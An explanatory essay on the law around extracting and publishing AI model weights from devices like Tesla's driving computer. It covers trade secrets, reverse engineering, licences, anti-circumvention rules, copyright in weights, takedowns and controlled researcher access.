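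According to the Justice Department's manual, a defendant who used improper means can't defeat a prosecution by showing that reverse engineering would also have worked. But the possibility of reverse engineering can reduce what the defendant has to pay. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* reports that in *ams-OSRAM v. Renesas*, a US appeals court measured the head start gained by misusing a secret from when someone could have reverse-engineered it, even if the defendant did so later. If courts apply this to AI models, a company that steals a model from a developer's office may owe less when the same model was readable in an app from the day of release.

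### Licence terms and second owners

Makers can forbid reverse engineering in their licences, but breaking a licence is not necessarily trade-secret misappropriation. In a California case, a software company accused Code Rebel of reverse-engineering its product in violation of the user licence and selling a competing one. National Law Review's *Reverse Engineering Software, Without More, Not Trade Secret Misappropriation in California* reports that a federal court dismissed the trade-secret claim. Such a company can still sue for breach of contract, but only if the defendant accepted the contract. Texas law favours makers more because it protects reverse engineering "unless prohibited".

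European makers have more to gain from a contract. Reverse engineering is lawful under the European Union's trade secrets directive "except when otherwise contractually agreed", although national law can limit such agreements. Using or disclosing a trade secret in breach of a contractual duty is also unlawful.

Resale weakens this protection because someone who buys a bare circuit board on eBay has probably never seen the terms the car's first owner accepted. The terms could still bind that buyer if the computer displays them at startup and the buyer accepts them.

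The buyer gets the hardware and the copy of the software stored on it. Under a rule called first sale in the US and exhaustion in Europe, the owner of a lawful copy can usually resell it but can't make more copies. Makers often try to avoid this rule by licensing their software instead of selling it. A second owner's rights then depend partly on the licence. Either way, the buyer gets no copyright in the software.

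### Breaking the lock

US law separately prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Chambers mentions exemptions for good-faith security research and for reverse engineering that makes products work together. The US government also grants temporary exemptions every three years. These have included vehicle repair, but an exemption to repair a car doesn't let the owner publish the software behind the lock.

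If weights have no copyright, a lock that protects only weights may fall outside this law. But Tesla's startup checks also protect its programs, and copyright can cover human-written code. A maker may be able to use its rights in the code against someone who wanted only the weights. The buyer could claim to be doing security research, but posting the whole model would make that claim harder to believe.

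The European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001) requires member states to prohibit knowingly bypassing effective technical protection, and to act against the sale of tools for doing it. *Exceptions to the restricted acts*, part of the EU's directive on software, still allows people with a right to use a program to observe, study and test it to work out the ideas behind it. That right would help a researcher trying to understand Autopilot more than someone trying to distribute it.

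### Does anyone own the weights?

US copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court recently declined to review that rule, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*. People write the training program, but the program sets the model's weights. Chambers therefore considers weights unlikely to have copyright protection, and reports that no US decision had squarely established such protection by mid-2026. As bare numbers, weights are also unlikely to qualify for a patent.

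Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* identifies similar obstacles to copyright in Europe. It accepts that the people who control training might count as authors, but treats the purely technical function of each weight as a harder obstacle. It suggests using the EU's database right instead, which lasts 15 years and protects a substantial investment in collecting or presenting data. But courts don't count money spent on creating the data, and training arguably creates the weights. The right also covers only makers based in the EU, so it wouldn't help Tesla.

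A maker may find it easier to win a case against a competitor than against a hobbyist. The Beijing court that ruled for Douyin relied on China's law against unfair competition, so Douyin didn't need copyright in its weights. Some European countries have comparable laws against businesses that copy others' products. A hobbyist who posts a driving model for free may not be competing with anyone, so these laws may not apply.

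The best-known recent rulings on weights address a different question, whether a model is itself an illegal copy of the works used to train it. In November 2025, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image generator was such a copy. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes the judge's finding that the weights "do not store an infringing copy". A week later, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics and that this counted as reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

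Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the Munich case as pending at a higher court. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if it never contained a copy of the work, according to Tobitt (2025), *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*. The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). In the US, the Copyright Act doesn't specify whether weights are a copy, but a work might count as fixed in them if someone can reliably reproduce it from them, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026).

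These cases matter to anyone who posts a stolen model, because if the model is a copy of the works it has memorised, posting it distributes those works too. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) warns that in that case courts might stop a model's distribution or even order the destruction of copies. According to Hogan Lovells' *United Kingdom*, the judge in the Getty case accepted that downloading a model can count as importing it into the UK, so people who download a stolen model could also be affected. Someone who posted a language model from a phone could therefore face more legal risk from novelists and songwriters than from the company that trained it. A driving model is less likely to raise this problem because it is unlikely to have memorised books or songs.

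### After the file is online

The European Union's directive requires courts to offer fast temporary orders because a company can't restore a secret after its publication. If the person who posted the model broke the law, a court can order them to stop. It can also act against people who downloaded the file and knew, or should have known, that someone was disclosing it unlawfully. But if the buyer extracted and posted the weights lawfully, the people who downloaded them haven't broken these rules either.

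Makers have reason to act quickly, because once information is in the public domain, courts shouldn't enforce a ban against people who weren't responsible for putting it there. A maker that waits a year after its model is posted online may still have a claim against the person who posted it, but probably not against a company that later builds a product on it.

The maker can also ask websites to remove the file, usually with a copyright notice. Such a notice is weaker if the file contains only weights. Tesla would have a stronger case if the buyer had posted its program code along with the model.

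### The case for letting outsiders in

Kühnapfel and colleagues argue that although their attack threatens Tesla's weights, it also lets outsiders look for privacy violations, investigate accidents and find weaknesses, including to adversarial attacks. According to the Chaos Computer Club's summary of their earlier talk, Tesla's security keeps data, including camera recordings, from crash investigators.

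There is good evidence that extracting data and models from devices can reveal information their makers haven't disclosed. In the $243 million crash lawsuit against Tesla, a hacker found data that the company had claimed nobody could find. Researchers had to extract Google's nudity filter and Apple's message filters to discover that they could make serious mistakes. The companies had no obvious reason to publish those results themselves.

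Kühnapfel and colleagues warn that opportunities for such work are shrinking. Tesla now encrypts its computers' storage, and the researchers recommend handling keys in the chip's key slots whenever possible. If Tesla follows that advice, both investigators and thieves will find it much harder to extract the weight key.

Makers can reply that the same access helps competitors and people who want to fool a car's cameras. They can also argue that companies would invest less in models anyone could copy, and this concern about investment is one of the EU's main reasons for protecting trade secrets. The loss to competitors is plausible, though a driving model is hard to use without the maker's hardware. The safety risk is harder to dismiss, because a car's owner can't easily avoid an altered road sign.

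Most of the public benefits don't require anyone to post the weights. A crash investigator needs recordings and logs from one particular car. A privacy researcher needs to see what the car stores and sends. Someone testing for adversarial examples benefits from having the weights, but can publish the results without posting the weights.

European law partly reflects this difference. A court must reject a trade-secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the public interest. A researcher who found that a car was secretly recording its passengers could probably rely on this exception. It applies less clearly to a researcher who was looking for safety problems in general and found no wrongdoing. It would also be hard to justify publishing all of a model's weights to expose one illegal practice.

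### Giving researchers controlled access

Makers could let approved researchers study a model under an agreement that allows them to publish their findings but not the weights. Tesla already does something similar when it gives remote login keys to people who have found a serious flaw. But that programme rewards researchers who have already broken in, and Tesla decides who qualifies.

Courts have a more independent way to handle secrets. Under the European Union's trade secrets directive, a court can restrict confidential evidence to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The directive also leaves governments free to require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities. A safety regulator could use such powers to choose the researchers itself and give them unlocked computers, so a maker couldn't exclude its critics.

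Researchers would also need to know that they were testing the same model that customers have. Attestation could prove that the hash of the model on a research computer matched the one in ordinary cars. But if Tesla controlled the signing keys, the regulator would still have to check some computers bought from ordinary sellers.

Controlled access would do little to help someone injured in a crash, because the evidence is in their own car rather than in a laboratory. A law requiring makers to hand over crash recordings in a readable form would help more, and makers could comply without disclosing the model's weights.
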